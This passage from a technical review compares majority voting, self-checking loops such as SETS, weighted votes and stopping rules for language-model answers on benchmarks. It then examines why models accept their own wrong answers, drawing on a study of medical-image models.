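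Average accuracy over all 198 questions could still rise, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because an answer with even a small lead wins the vote almost every time. If the right answer appears in 25% of responses and a wrong one in 50%, voting lowers accuracy on that question by about 25 points. If the right answer leads with 40%, voting raises accuracy by about 60 points, enough to offset two such losses. The largest loss on any question was 47 points, and the largest gain was 70.

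Strong agreement was a poor sign that the vote was right. When at least 75% of Qwen's responses agreed, the leading answer was correct on only 52.5% of questions. For Llama, the figure was 28.6%, slightly below the 30.4% on questions where fewer than half agreed. The study does not explain this. Choosing the best number of responses for each question, from 1 to 64, would have raised accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama, but that choice requires knowing the right answers.

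These models are small and have no separate reasoning mode, and Llama's single responses were barely better than guessing among four options. The high share of harmed questions may not carry over to stronger models or easier benchmarks. An attempt to include reasoning models failed because getting enough complete answers from them cost too much.

### Matching answers, missing answers and ties

Before counting votes, a program has to decide which answers are the same. Suppose seven responses give 1/2, 1/2, 0.5, 0.5, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Exact text matching returns 1/4 with three votes, while a program that recognises 1/2 and 0.5 as equal returns 1/2 with four. Chen and colleagues use exact matching in SETS because their benchmarks have well-structured answers. Where answers vary in form, they suggest that a language model could judge whether two are equivalent. This adds a source of error, since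 the model might treat 3.14 and $\pi$ as equal when a question asks for an exact value.

Before the vote, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* drops responses that contain no readable answer. This made little difference for its two main models, which gave readable answers at least 98.6% of the time. Reasoning models can lose far more responses to length limits. In small trials, MiniMax-M2.7 reached an answer in 65% of its responses with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 59% of its responses with a limit of 8,192 tokens and in none with a limit of 4,096. Length limits remove the longest attempts, so the vote counts only the shorter ones, whose most common answer may be different.

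SETS breaks ties at random, while *When Self-Consistency Backfires* takes the tied answer that comes first in alphabetical order. Alphabetical order makes results repeatable but favours option A on multiple-choice questions. In that study, the choice of tie-breaking rule changed accuracy only in the third decimal place. Ties matter more when there are few votes. With two possible answers and random tie-breaking, adding one vote to an odd number of votes doesn't change accuracy, so two responses are no better than one. Filtering makes ties more common because it leaves fewer votes.

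Voting methods also differ in how they treat responses that the checker never accepted. Filter-Vote ignores them unless the checker accepted none at all, whereas SETS counts the last response from a branch even if the model never accepted it. A compromise is to count every response but give more weight to those that do well in the check.

### Weighting votes by the checker's score

In a weighted vote, each response adds its score from the checker to the total for its answer. With many samples, the winner is the answer with the largest product of frequency and average score. If the only scores are 0 and 1, the weighted vote is the same as the filtered vote. Finer scores keep information that a pass-or-fail verdict discards, and they rarely produce ties.

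The effect on ties is clear in results from Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*. They added a small scoring layer to a version of Qwen2.5-7B compressed for mobile devices and trained it on responses with known grades. After each response, a short prompt asks whether the solution is correct, and the layer turns the model's internal state into a score. This costs about as much as generating one more token per response. On MATH-500, it had the largest effect with two responses:

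| Responses | Plain vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| 2 | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| 4 | 75.1% | 76.1% |
| 8 | 77.5% | 78.2% |

Scores based on the model's own verdicts are less reliable. Chen and colleagues tried a version of SETS that weights each answer by the share of checks it passed. This generally did better than the plain vote on Trip Planning, MATH-500, logic puzzles and LiveCodeBench, but the plain vote did better on Meeting Planning and AIME. They conclude that these scores may measure confidence better on some tasks than on others.

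The probability a model assigns to its own answer seems to be even less useful for choosing between responses to the same question. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* measured this probability at the point where Qwen wrote the letter of its chosen option. Even in responses that disagreed with the leading answer, the odds of the chosen letter over the next most likely one were typically about 780 million to one. Correct responses had slightly higher confidence than wrong ones across different questions, but there was no detectable difference between correct and wrong responses to the same question.

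Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, used a separate checker with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it to give correct responses higher scores than wrong ones on maths problems with known answers. It reads a response once and outputs a number, without writing out a check. They used it to choose among 32 responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B:

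| Selection rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response, no selection | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Plain vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Highest-scoring response | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Choosing the highest-scoring response did worse than a plain vote on all three maths sets. With more responses, at least one wrong response is more likely to have a very high score. Combining the scores with the vote avoided this and beat plain voting by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gains there amount to less than one problem on average.

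The rule in the last row shares its name with the practice of rejecting a proof if any check finds a flaw, but it works differently. It averages the scores for each answer and subtracts a penalty that is larger for rarer answers:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \left(\bar r_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1}\right),$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the average score of answer $a$, $n_a$ is the number of responses that give it, and $N$ is the total number of responses. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance. At zero, only the average score matters, and as $\alpha$ becomes very large, the rule turns into a plain vote. Montgomery and colleagues chose 0.5 because it worked well on separate validation problems.

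This rule and the weighted vote can disagree. If 6 of 20 responses give the right answer with an average score of 0.9, and 9 give the same wrong answer with an average of 0.7, the weighted totals are 5.4 and 6.3, so the wrong answer wins the weighted vote. Under this rule with $\alpha = 0.5$, the penalties are 0.21 and 0.15, so the right answer wins with 0.69 against 0.55. A lone response with a perfect score would get only 0.25. As the number of samples grows, the penalty on any answer with a steady share of the votes shrinks towards zero. The outcome then depends almost entirely on the average scores, which helps only if the checker ranks the common answers correctly.

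The small checker scored the 32 responses in 1.7 seconds, using about 2% as much computation as generating them, which took nearly 24 minutes. Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter model that writes out its checks, used over 50% more computation to check each response once than the solver had used to write them all. At equal running time on AIME 2025, selection with the small checker was up to 15.3 percentage points more accurate than with Heimdall, because the small checker left nearly all the computation for new responses. Heimdall did better only at larger budgets, where extra responses added little. When it checked each response twice, it needed more than about 22 minutes per problem to do better.

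The small checker also did better when given only the final write-up, without the long reasoning before it. Montgomery and colleagues suggest that the reasoning adds more noise than information.

### When to stop sampling

If the first few responses agree, further ones are unlikely to change the result. Some methods therefore stop once a run of consecutive responses gives the same answer. Others calculate how likely the leading answer is to stay ahead. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes a common version, which Aggarwal and colleagues proposed in 2023. This version uses only the top two answers, with $v_1$ and $v_2$ votes, and assumes that every possible split between them is equally likely before sampling. The leading answer's true share of their combined votes then follows a $\mathrm{Beta}(v_1+1,\,v_2+1)$ distribution, and sampling stops when the probability that this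 share exceeds one half passes a threshold.

With a threshold of 95%, the rule stops at 4 votes to 0, 6 to 1 or 8 to 2. The error rate on some questions can still exceed 5%. If two answers are equally likely, the first four responses all agree 12.5% of the time, and the rule stops on an answer that is no more likely than the other. Checking after every response makes it more likely that the rule will stop on a chance lead. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) replaces the assumption that all splits are equally likely with prior information about the answers, which can reduce the number of samples.

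A stricter kind of rule stays valid however often the program checks the tally. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, build one from a betting game. Choose a candidate answer and start with a stake of 1. Multiply the stake by $1+\lambda$ for each vote for the candidate and by $1-\lambda$ for each vote for its rival:

$$E = (1+\lambda)^{N_{\text{candidate}}}\,(1-\lambda)^{N_{\text{rival}}}.$$

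If the candidate is not truly more frequent than the rival, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the stake reaches 20 at 8 votes to 0, 10 to 1 or 11 to 2, so in these cases the guarantee requires three or four more votes than the Beta rule. The full method also allows for answers that have not yet appeared. The user must choose the candidate independently of the votes being counted.

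Ota and colleagues extend the method to weighted votes, so it also works for filtered voting. A rejected response leaves the stake unchanged, and the test then shows whether the candidate has the larger product of frequency and acceptance rate.

The number of samples depends mainly on the gap between the top two answers. For a similar rule, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, estimate it as

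$$N \approx \frac{2(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the frequencies of the top two answers and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error rate. At 5%, a split of 80 to 20 needs about 17 samples. A split of 45 to 30, as in the earlier example, needs about 200, and they would confirm the wrong answer. With the stricter filter, the products are 27% and 22.5%, and confirming the right answer would take nearly 1,500 samples.

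A system with a limited sampling budget may do better not to answer when the vote is close. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that can stop sampling early, use the whole budget or refuse to answer. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the rule used 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed eight per question but refused 18.8% of the questions. On the harder MATH benchmark, 82.5% of its answers were correct, but it refused half of the difficult questions. These results come from a practical version without a proven error bound, because the version with one could not reach a decision with so few samples.

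All these rules test whether an answer is the most frequent one, not whether it is right. Liu and colleagues point out that their rule identifies a wrong leading answer with the same confidence as a right one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested a rule that accepted the leading answer if at least 75% of eight responses agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. This reduced the average number of samples to 40 for Qwen and 46 for Llama, but it did not avoid the questions on which voting does harm, and accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of always using 64.

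The rules also assume that samples are independent. Some systems write the opening of the reasoning once and generate several continuations from it. As *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) explains, agreement among those continuations may show only that an answer is common after that opening, not that it is common across the model's responses in general. Branches in SETS share only the question, so each one adds an independent vote. However, a program that runs all the branches at once can't save compute by skipping the later ones. Running them in small batches is a compromise.

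Stopping rules also affect what users pay when the price depends on the number of answers. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that a dishonest provider could generate more answers than necessary and make it appear that the stopping rule required each extra one.

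## Measured gains over plain voting at equal cost

A check takes about as much compute as another response, which would have added a vote. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the result more than extra responses would. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's estimate of how many votes it takes to settle a question gives a rough idea of when that happens. Suppose a check takes the same compute as a response, and the checker accepts 90% of correct responses and 40% of those with the most common wrong answer. The table shows the compute needed, measured in responses, for the right answer to win with at most a 5% chance of error.

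| Right answer's share | Leading wrong answer's share | Plain vote | Filtered vote, including checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 30 | 35 |
| 40% | 30% | 420 | 100 |
| 30% | 45% | Impossible | 670 |

When the right answer has a clear lead, extra samples use compute slightly more efficiently than checks. When the vote is close, checks need much less compute, and when a wrong answer leads, no number of extra samples helps. The gain on a benchmark therefore depends on the checker and on how many questions of each kind the benchmark contains.

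### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing methods at an equal number of responses hides the cost of checking. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, had Llama-3.1-8B solve maths problems, and had a version of the same model trained for checking examine each solution 32 times. Picking the solution with the best average verdict matched a plain vote over four times as many solutions. But if a check costs $\lambda$ times as much as a solution, then $S$ solutions with $V$ checks each cost

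$$C = S\,(1 + \lambda V).$$

Here each check used twice as much compute as a solution ($\lambda = 2$), so one solution with its 32 checks used as much compute as 65 plain solutions. The method with checks needed a quarter as many solutions as plain voting but used about 16 times as much compute.

Chen and colleagues compared methods by output tokens, which cost more than input tokens, and reached the same conclusions when they counted calls or money instead. They tuned each method separately for each budget, because a method can look bad when its settings suit a different budget. However, they chose the best settings using the known answers to the test questions. This probably favours SETS, which had up to 500 combinations of branches and rounds to choose from, while the plain vote had at most 100 settings. With more scores to pick from, the best SETS score is more likely to be partly due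 to luck.

In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) fixed the settings in advance, which avoids this problem but may underrate some methods. Mirzaei sampled 16 responses per question and repeatedly drew smaller sets from them to estimate the accuracy and cost of a vote of any size. Mirzaei could then compare each method with a plain vote at that method's measured cost.

Counting only output tokens understates the compute used by methods that reread their own work. When a model in Mirzaei's study picked the best of its eight responses, it read at least 1.25 input tokens per output token, compared with at most 0.37 for plain voting. In one test, this method trailed voting by 14.1 percentage points when only output tokens were counted, and by 16.8 when input tokens were included.

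Waiting time can also affect which method does better. With equal computation on MATH-500, the revision method of Bilal and colleagues was as accurate as plain voting, but it took a median of 78.5 seconds per question while voting took 176.5. Voting was slower because it ran its samples in a few parallel streams, each producing one response after another. When the researchers gave both methods the same limit on sequential steps, they were again equally accurate, but voting used less than half the computation.

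### SETS on six benchmarks

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods at fixed settings, running each three times with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model that Google has since replaced with several newer generations. The plain vote used 100 responses, and the filtered vote used 50 responses with one check each. Self-Refine, the loop with a single branch, ran for up to five rounds. SETS used 20 branches of up to three rounds each. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of output tokens per question in brackets.

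| Benchmark | Plain vote | Filtered vote | Self-Refine | SETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip Planning | 49.9% (35,000) | 60.6% (45,000) | 59.5% (4,200) | 68.5% (48,000) |
| Meeting Planning | 48.8% (56,000) | 55.7% (73,000) | 54.1% (4,700) | 59.6% (63,000) |
| LiveCodeBench (program output) | 54.3% (17,000) | 64.9% (30,000) | 74.9% (1,100) | 77.8% (21,000) |
| LiveBench Reasoning (logic puzzles) | 52.2% (46,000) | 58.7% (50,000) | 48.0% (1,500) | 60.7% (30,000) |
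| MATH-500 | 87.8% (47,000) | 88.7% (47,000) | 87.8% (1,400) | 89.3% (25,000) |
| AIME 2024–2025 | 32.2% (83,000) | 28.3% (84,000) | 23.3% (5,200) | 33.3% (81,000) |

SETS beat the plain vote by 23.5 percentage points on LiveCodeBench, 18.6 on Trip Planning and 10.8 on Meeting Planning, but by only 1.5 on MATH-500 and 1.1 on AIME. It used 37% more tokens than the plain vote on Trip Planning and 25% more on LiveCodeBench, but only about half as many on MATH-500. The extra tokens probably explain little of the gain, because Chen and colleagues gave the plain vote 100 responses, a point beyond which more votes added almost nothing. SETS also led on all six benchmarks when the researchers tuned each method for each budget.

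The gain seems to depend on how much voting helps by itself. In the separate correction test, Gemini 1.5 Pro's first answers on LiveCodeBench were right 53.2% of the time, and a vote over 100 responses added only about one point, evidently because the model was repeating the same errors. A single branch of checking and correction reached 74.9% with about a fifteenth of the vote's tokens. SETS also beat the oracle accuracy of plain sampling on this benchmark, so correction found right answers that repeated sampling had missed. On AIME, voting raised accuracy from 23.3% to 32.2%, which left less for the loop to add.

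The filtered vote scored 28.3% on AIME and the plain vote scored 32.2%, a difference of just over two problems out of 60. The filtered vote may have done worse partly because it counted far fewer votes. In the detection test, the model accepted about 23 of its 60 AIME answers, 10 right and 13 wrong. At that rate, about 19 of the 50 responses would pass the check, while the plain vote counted 100. SETS effectively tied with the plain vote, finishing ahead by less than one problem.

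Chen and colleagues also tried showing the model all the answers and asking it to choose one. This scored 75.9% on MATH-500 and 8.9% on AIME, worse than the model's first answers on both. Choosing from a long list of answers is evidently much harder for this model than judging them one at a time.

### The loop is no substitute for a stronger model

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 2025, can answer with or without a long period of reasoning first. Chen and colleagues used this to test whether SETS could make up for a weaker mode. These are the results with a budget of one million output tokens per question:

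| Benchmark | Non-thinking, SETS | Thinking, plain vote | Thinking, SETS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip Planning | 64.6% | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| Meeting Planning | 70.5% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 94.1% | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 82.7% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| MATH-500 | 94.2% | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| AIME 2024–2025 | 66.7% | 70.0% | 73.3% |

The thinking mode with a plain vote beat the non-thinking mode with SETS on every benchmark. With only 100,000 tokens, the non-thinking mode was about one point ahead on each of the two planning tasks, perhaps because that budget covers few long thinking responses. On MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench, the non-thinking mode did not improve with the tenfold increase in budget.

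Adding SETS to the thinking mode still helped, but the gains were mostly smaller than with Gemini 1.5 Pro. On LiveCodeBench, the gain shrank from 23.5 points to 0.7, because the plain vote was already right more than 95% of the time. Only Meeting Planning kept a gain of about ten points. SETS scored slightly below the plain vote on the logic puzzles with the smaller budget.

A model can also be too weak to benefit from the loop. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, SETS did worse than plain voting on MATH-500. On Trip Planning, every method failed completely because the model couldn't produce a valid plan. SETS helped on the logic puzzles and LiveCodeBench, where the model could write plausible answers and criticise them. The much larger Qwen3-235B gained on all four benchmarks that Chen and colleagues tried.

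### Two hundred responses with fifty checks each

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, tested what happens when a model spends far more on checking. They also used Gemini 1.5 Pro, and their method has no correction step:

1. Sample 200 responses to the question.
2. Check each response 50 times. In each check, the model rewrites the response as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, then looks for errors.
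3. Score each response by the share of checks that accept it.
4. If the top responses have nearly equal scores but different answers, compare them in pairs, 100 times per pair, and return the one that wins the most pairings. Otherwise, return the response with the highest score.

The table gives the number of questions solved in a single run.

| Benchmark (questions) | One response | Vote over 200 | Vote over 1,000 | 200 responses with checks |
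|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Exam II (15) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| MATH-500 (500) | 426 | 460 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 120 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 73 | 97 |

One AIME problem shows how the method can succeed where voting cannot. Of the 200 responses, 124 gave the answer 1, and a single response gave the correct answer, 601. That response passed 98% of its checks. The responses that gave the answer 1 passed no more than 36%, and the best-scoring wrong answer passed 76%.

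Comparing responses with each other contributed much of the gain. Without this comparison (step 4), the method solved 457 of the MATH-500 problems, three fewer than the plain vote. Zhao and colleagues also found that sampling more responses made selection more accurate on questions with at least one correct response, even though there were more wrong responses to rule out. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to include a clearly written correct solution, which is easier to verify.

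The comparison is not at equal cost. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the full procedure takes about 130 million output tokens for one AIME question, or about $650 at the prices of the time. Discarding weak responses after ten checks reduced the cost to about $200. Chen and colleagues' plain votes on AIME used about 830 tokens per response with the same model, so 130 million tokens would be enough for more than 150,000 votes. The extra votes would probably not have helped, since a vote over 10,000 responses was no more accurate on AIME than a vote over 50. At this scale, checking achieved gains that more sampling could not, but few users would pay that much for them.

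The MATH-500 results also depend heavily on the test set-up. With the same model, plain voting scored 92.0% in this study and 87.8% in Chen and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that Zhao and colleagues used a language model to judge answers rather than matching text. The 4.2-point gap between the baselines is almost three times the gain from checking in either study.

### Solving or checking on a fixed budget

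Singhi and colleagues varied the number of solutions and the number of checks per solution, and compared the results with plain voting that used the same total compute. Plain voting was better at small compute budgets, and checking was better only at large ones.

| Solver and checker | Benchmark | Compute needed to match voting | Largest reported gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained checker | MATH | 8 times | 3.8%, with 128 times the compute |
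| Qwen2.5-7B, trained checker | MATH | 64 times | 5.4%, with 512 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained checker | AIME 2024 | 16 times | Nearly double, with 256 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, no extra training | MATH | 4 times | 1.7%, with 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, no extra training | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5%, with 16 times |

The crossover comes late because voting gets most of its benefit from the first solutions. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, voting accuracy stopped rising at about 128 solutions, and until then generating another solution was a better use of compute than checking existing ones. The hardest problems gained most from checking, by up to 30% relative to voting. This fits the estimate for questions where a wrong answer gets the most votes.

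A system that does check its solutions should still use most of any increase in compute to generate new ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks per solution as $C^{0.39}$, where $C$ is the compute budget. With ten times the compute, the system should therefore generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often.

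These results may understate how well checking works in general. Singhi and colleagues returned the single solution with the best average verdict, and Montgomery and colleagues found that this rule did worse than a vote weighted by the same kind of score. A filtered or weighted vote might overtake plain voting at a smaller budget. All the models in the table have since been superseded, but QwQ-32B, an early reasoning model, showed the same crossover as the others.

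### Equal-cost tests from 2026

The equal-cost studies published in 2026 are less favourable to self-checking than the SETS results. These studies used open models with at most 32 billion parameters as solvers, some of them from 2024, so they don't show how the largest current models would do.

Mirzaei's July study tested seven methods on GSM8K and MATH-500 with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Of 36 comparisons with plain voting at equal compute, none showed a reliable gain and ten showed a reliable loss. In all ten, the model judged or rewrote its own output. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine trailed voting by 3.6 points on GSM8K and 6.3 on MATH-500. However, this version of Self-Refine always ran three rounds, so the model rewrote its correct answers too, and the method returned a single answer instead of voting over several branches. The study is therefore better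 evidence about revision alone than about SETS.

In one of Mirzaei's tests, which needs no adjustment for compute, either the model chose the best of its eight responses or a program took a vote, picking the most common answer among them. Voting scored 17.3 points higher for the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the advantage was only 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

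A November study by Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, reached a similar result with other small models. When four responses disagreed, the model made one extra call to check the competing answers. This check lowered accuracy, compared with a plain vote over the same four responses, by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 2.3 on MATH-500 and 2.2 on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance questions, though the last drop could be chance. Half of the problems were altered versions of the originals. The study didn't test a plain vote with as much compute as self-checking, but self-checking was already less accurate than a vote that used less.

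More elaborate checking may do better than plain voting, but the evidence is not precise enough to tell. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a system that breaks an answer into steps, has language models judge each step, and declines to answer if the steps don't pass. It mainly used Qwen3-14B, with gpt-oss-20b rewriting the answers as steps. On 100 GPQA questions, it answered 35% and was right on 87.6% of those. It used about as many output tokens per question as eight plain responses. A vote over eight plain responses that answered only when agreement was high also answered 35% of the questions, and was right on 82.9% of those. The difference of 4.8 points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5.

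The system's input was also far longer than its output. Including input, it used as many tokens as 19 plain responses. A vote over 30 responses used 1.57 times the system's total tokens, answered 41% of the questions, and was right on 92.7% of those it answered.

Bilal and colleagues' October study includes Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, both released in 2026. Across five models from several families, plain voting beat their revision method by an average of 1.5 points at equal computation. On LiveBench Reasoning, voting was better for all five, by up to 20.4 points. SETS had beaten voting by 8.5 points on the same kinds of logic puzzle with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Bilal and colleagues' method uses no verdicts and their models are much smaller, so it is unclear which difference explains the reversal.

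Extra compute can also be used to collect more votes only where the vote is close. Xiao (2026) did this in *Route-Verify-Vote*, using a compressed 28-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 on 1,000 commonsense reasoning questions that can each have several correct options. The system starts with 32 responses and adds 32 at a time until the leading answer is at least 12 votes ahead or the total reaches 512.

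| Responses per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% |
| 16 | 74.6% |
| 32 | 75.9% |
| 64 | 76.6% |
| 512 | 77.3% |
| Adaptive, 63.4 on average | 77.3% |

The adaptive vote matched the accuracy of 512 responses per question with about an eighth as many. It scored 0.7 points higher than a fixed 64 responses per question while using almost the same number, but Xiao didn't count tokens, and questions with close votes may need longer responses. Adding votes from a second model in three subject areas raised accuracy to 79.4%, but Xiao chose those areas using feedback from the official test, so some of that gain may not carry over to new questions.

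Every response in the table includes the system's "verify" step, an instruction to judge each option within the same response, so these figures don't measure the value of checking. They do provide a stronger baseline, because a loop that beats a fixed number of votes might not beat the same number of votes concentrated on the close questions. Concentrating votes this way doesn't always improve accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* found that none of 22 versions of the early-agreement rule was meaningfully more accurate than always taking 64 responses.

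## Why models accept their own wrong answers

### A flight in the wrong direction

Chen and colleagues print the full text of one check in which the model accepted an invalid plan. The task was to plan a 16-day trip to four cities, with each travel day counting for both cities. The traveller wanted five days in Paris, six in Athens, six in Santorini and two in Stockholm, and had to meet a friend in Paris between days 1 and 5 and attend a wedding in Athens between days 5 and 10. Direct flights connected Paris with Stockholm and Athens, and Athens with Santorini and Stockholm. The fifth and last connection was worded differently, as flights "from Stockholm to Santorini".

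| City | Plan the model accepted | A valid plan |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | Days 1–5 | Days 1–5 |
| Athens | Days 5–10 | Days 5–10 |
| Stockholm | Days 15–16 | Days 10–11 |
| Santorini | Days 10–15 | Days 11–16 |

The accepted plan has the traveller flying from Santorini to Stockholm on day 15, but no such flight is on the list. Visiting Stockholm before Santorini solves the problem. The traveller would fly from Athens to Stockholm on day 10 and from Stockholm to Santorini on day 11. Both flights are on the list, and every stay keeps its required length.

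When checking the plan, the model first copied out the flights, correctly listing one from Stockholm to Santorini. A few lines later, it marked the leg from Santorini to Stockholm as correct and accepted the plan. SETS therefore counts the invalid plan in its majority vote. Chen and colleagues attribute most such failures to hallucination, in which the model generates false or nonsensical reasoning. That describes the mistake but doesn't explain why it led the model to accept the plan.

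### Three explanations and how to test them

The model may be too lenient, accepting most answers whoever wrote them. It may instead be swayed by seeing an answer already written down. Someone who reads "Santorini to Stockholm" in a plan can easily match the two city names to the list without noticing their order. Or the model may have misread the task in the same way twice. The other four connections work in both directions, and a model that assumed the same of the fifth when writing the plan could easily assume it again when checking.

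One example can't separate these explanations, since all three predict that the model accepts the plan. They make different predictions about other tests:

| Test | Leniency | Pull of the visible answer | Shared misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check other models' wrong answers, with the authors hidden | Accepts them as often as its own | Accepts them as often as its own | Accepts its own more often |
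| Solve the question again without seeing the answer | No prediction | Often avoids the error | Repeats the error |
| Examine the evidence before seeing the answer | No change | Accepts fewer errors | Little change |
| Judge two incompatible answers in separate calls | Accepts both | Accepts both | Accepts only one |

The explanations can also be true together, in different proportions for different tasks.

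### Six models checking medical images

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran versions of all four tests on six small open-weight vision-language models, which take images as well as text, using five datasets of questions about medical images. Each model answered the questions and then judged its own answers.

On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, ranging from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. The reported scores imply that they also accepted about 81% of their right answers, so acceptance was weak evidence that an answer was right. When the researchers replaced each image with the most similar other image in the dataset, the models still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70% of the right ones. This is consistent with a checker that accepts most answers regardless of the evidence, although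 some of the replacement images may have shown the same finding.

Leniency doesn't fully explain why models accept their own wrong answers. Each of the six models judged every wrong answer from all six, without being told which model had written it, for a total of 122,364 verdicts. After adjustment for how lenient each checker was and for how easily checkers in general accepted each model's errors, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the checker had produced it. Odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. If a checker accepts half of comparable errors by other models, it would accept about 70% of its own at the low end of this range and about 90% at the high end.

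Models may accept their own wrong answers more often because they favour their own phrasing, even when no author is named. Jin and colleagues looked for such a general preference with 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, the six checkers accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. The gap for right answers was 10.5 points, more than half as large. The 7.1-point difference between these gaps (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0) comes largely from Gemma-4, and the average for the other five models is only 3.3 points.

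Style may not be the reason a model accepts its own right answers more often than another model's. A model that checks an answer by solving the question again will tend to agree with its earlier answer, right or wrong. It will agree less often with another model's right answers, because some of them are to questions it gets wrong itself.

The test with hidden answers supports this account. When the models retried questions they had got wrong, without seeing their first answer, the new answer matched or was compatible with the old error in 79.0% of cases. In a separate rescoring of 1,503 cases, only 8.3% of the new answers were right. The visible answer therefore can't be the main cause of most of these errors. However, a related test in the same study repeated the original prompt at temperature zero, which leaves little room for a different answer. If the hidden-answer test used the same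 settings, some of the 79.0% reflects repeatable decoding rather than a persistent misreading.

Seeing a proposed answer seems to make models somewhat more likely to accept it. In one variant, the models described what they saw in the image before seeing the proposed answer. The false acceptance rate fell by 14 points on average, but the false rejection rate rose by more than nine (calculated from the reported scores), so most of the change was a shift towards rejecting more answers of every kind. A more striking result came from Phi-4-Multimodal, which was tested on 255 questions where it had accepted one answer and then given a different one when solving the question again. When asked to judge each answer in turn, it accepted both in 73% of cases. Where the two answers were a plain yes and a plain no, it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases. A shared misreading can't explain that result, although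 the test used only questions on which the model had already contradicted itself.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the checks lack an observation that could prove the answer wrong. In a small experiment with 40 images, they asked whether a marked region lay left or right of the centre, or above or below it. Five of the models gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts. Adding the region's position along the irrelevant axis didn't help (44%), but adding its position along the relevant axis, which settled the question, raised the figure to 57%. Their checking method, MirageCheck, is based on the idea that relevant evidence helps where extra information doesn't. But 57% is low for a question whose answer follows directly from the number supplied, so these models also had trouble using the evidence they were given.

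### Errors that lock in over several rounds

The same study ran a loop of up to five rounds. In each round, a new call judged the current answer, and the next prompt included the verdict and explanation with a request for a corrected answer. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the answers that were wrong at the start were still wrong at the end and had been accepted. Only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up right. Average accuracy over all questions fell from 41.2% to 38.6% because the loop changed more right answers to wrong ones than it corrected.

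By the end, the checker had accepted 87.7% of the initially wrong answers at least once, most of them at the first check. Later rounds contributed only about 9 to 15 percentage points of that total. They gave the checker more chances to accept an error but very few chances to fix one.

The stop-on-acceptance model used earlier for correction gives a similar result. With a false acceptance rate of 71% and the 8.3% correction success rate from the test with hidden answers, about 3% of branches that start with a wrong answer end with a right one. The close match may be partly luck, since the two loops differ in detail, but the calculation shows that these two rates are enough to produce lock-in.

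### How far the medical results carry over

The 71.0% figure probably overstates the problem for other tasks. In a smaller comparison by Jin and colleagues, five models had false acceptance rates 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones. The models are also small, at most about eight billion parameters, and gave short answers without a chain of thought. Above all, checking an answer about a scan means looking for the same shadow or counting the same lesions again, so it should be no easier than answering the question. By contrast, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted only 28% of its wrong answers on AIME problems.

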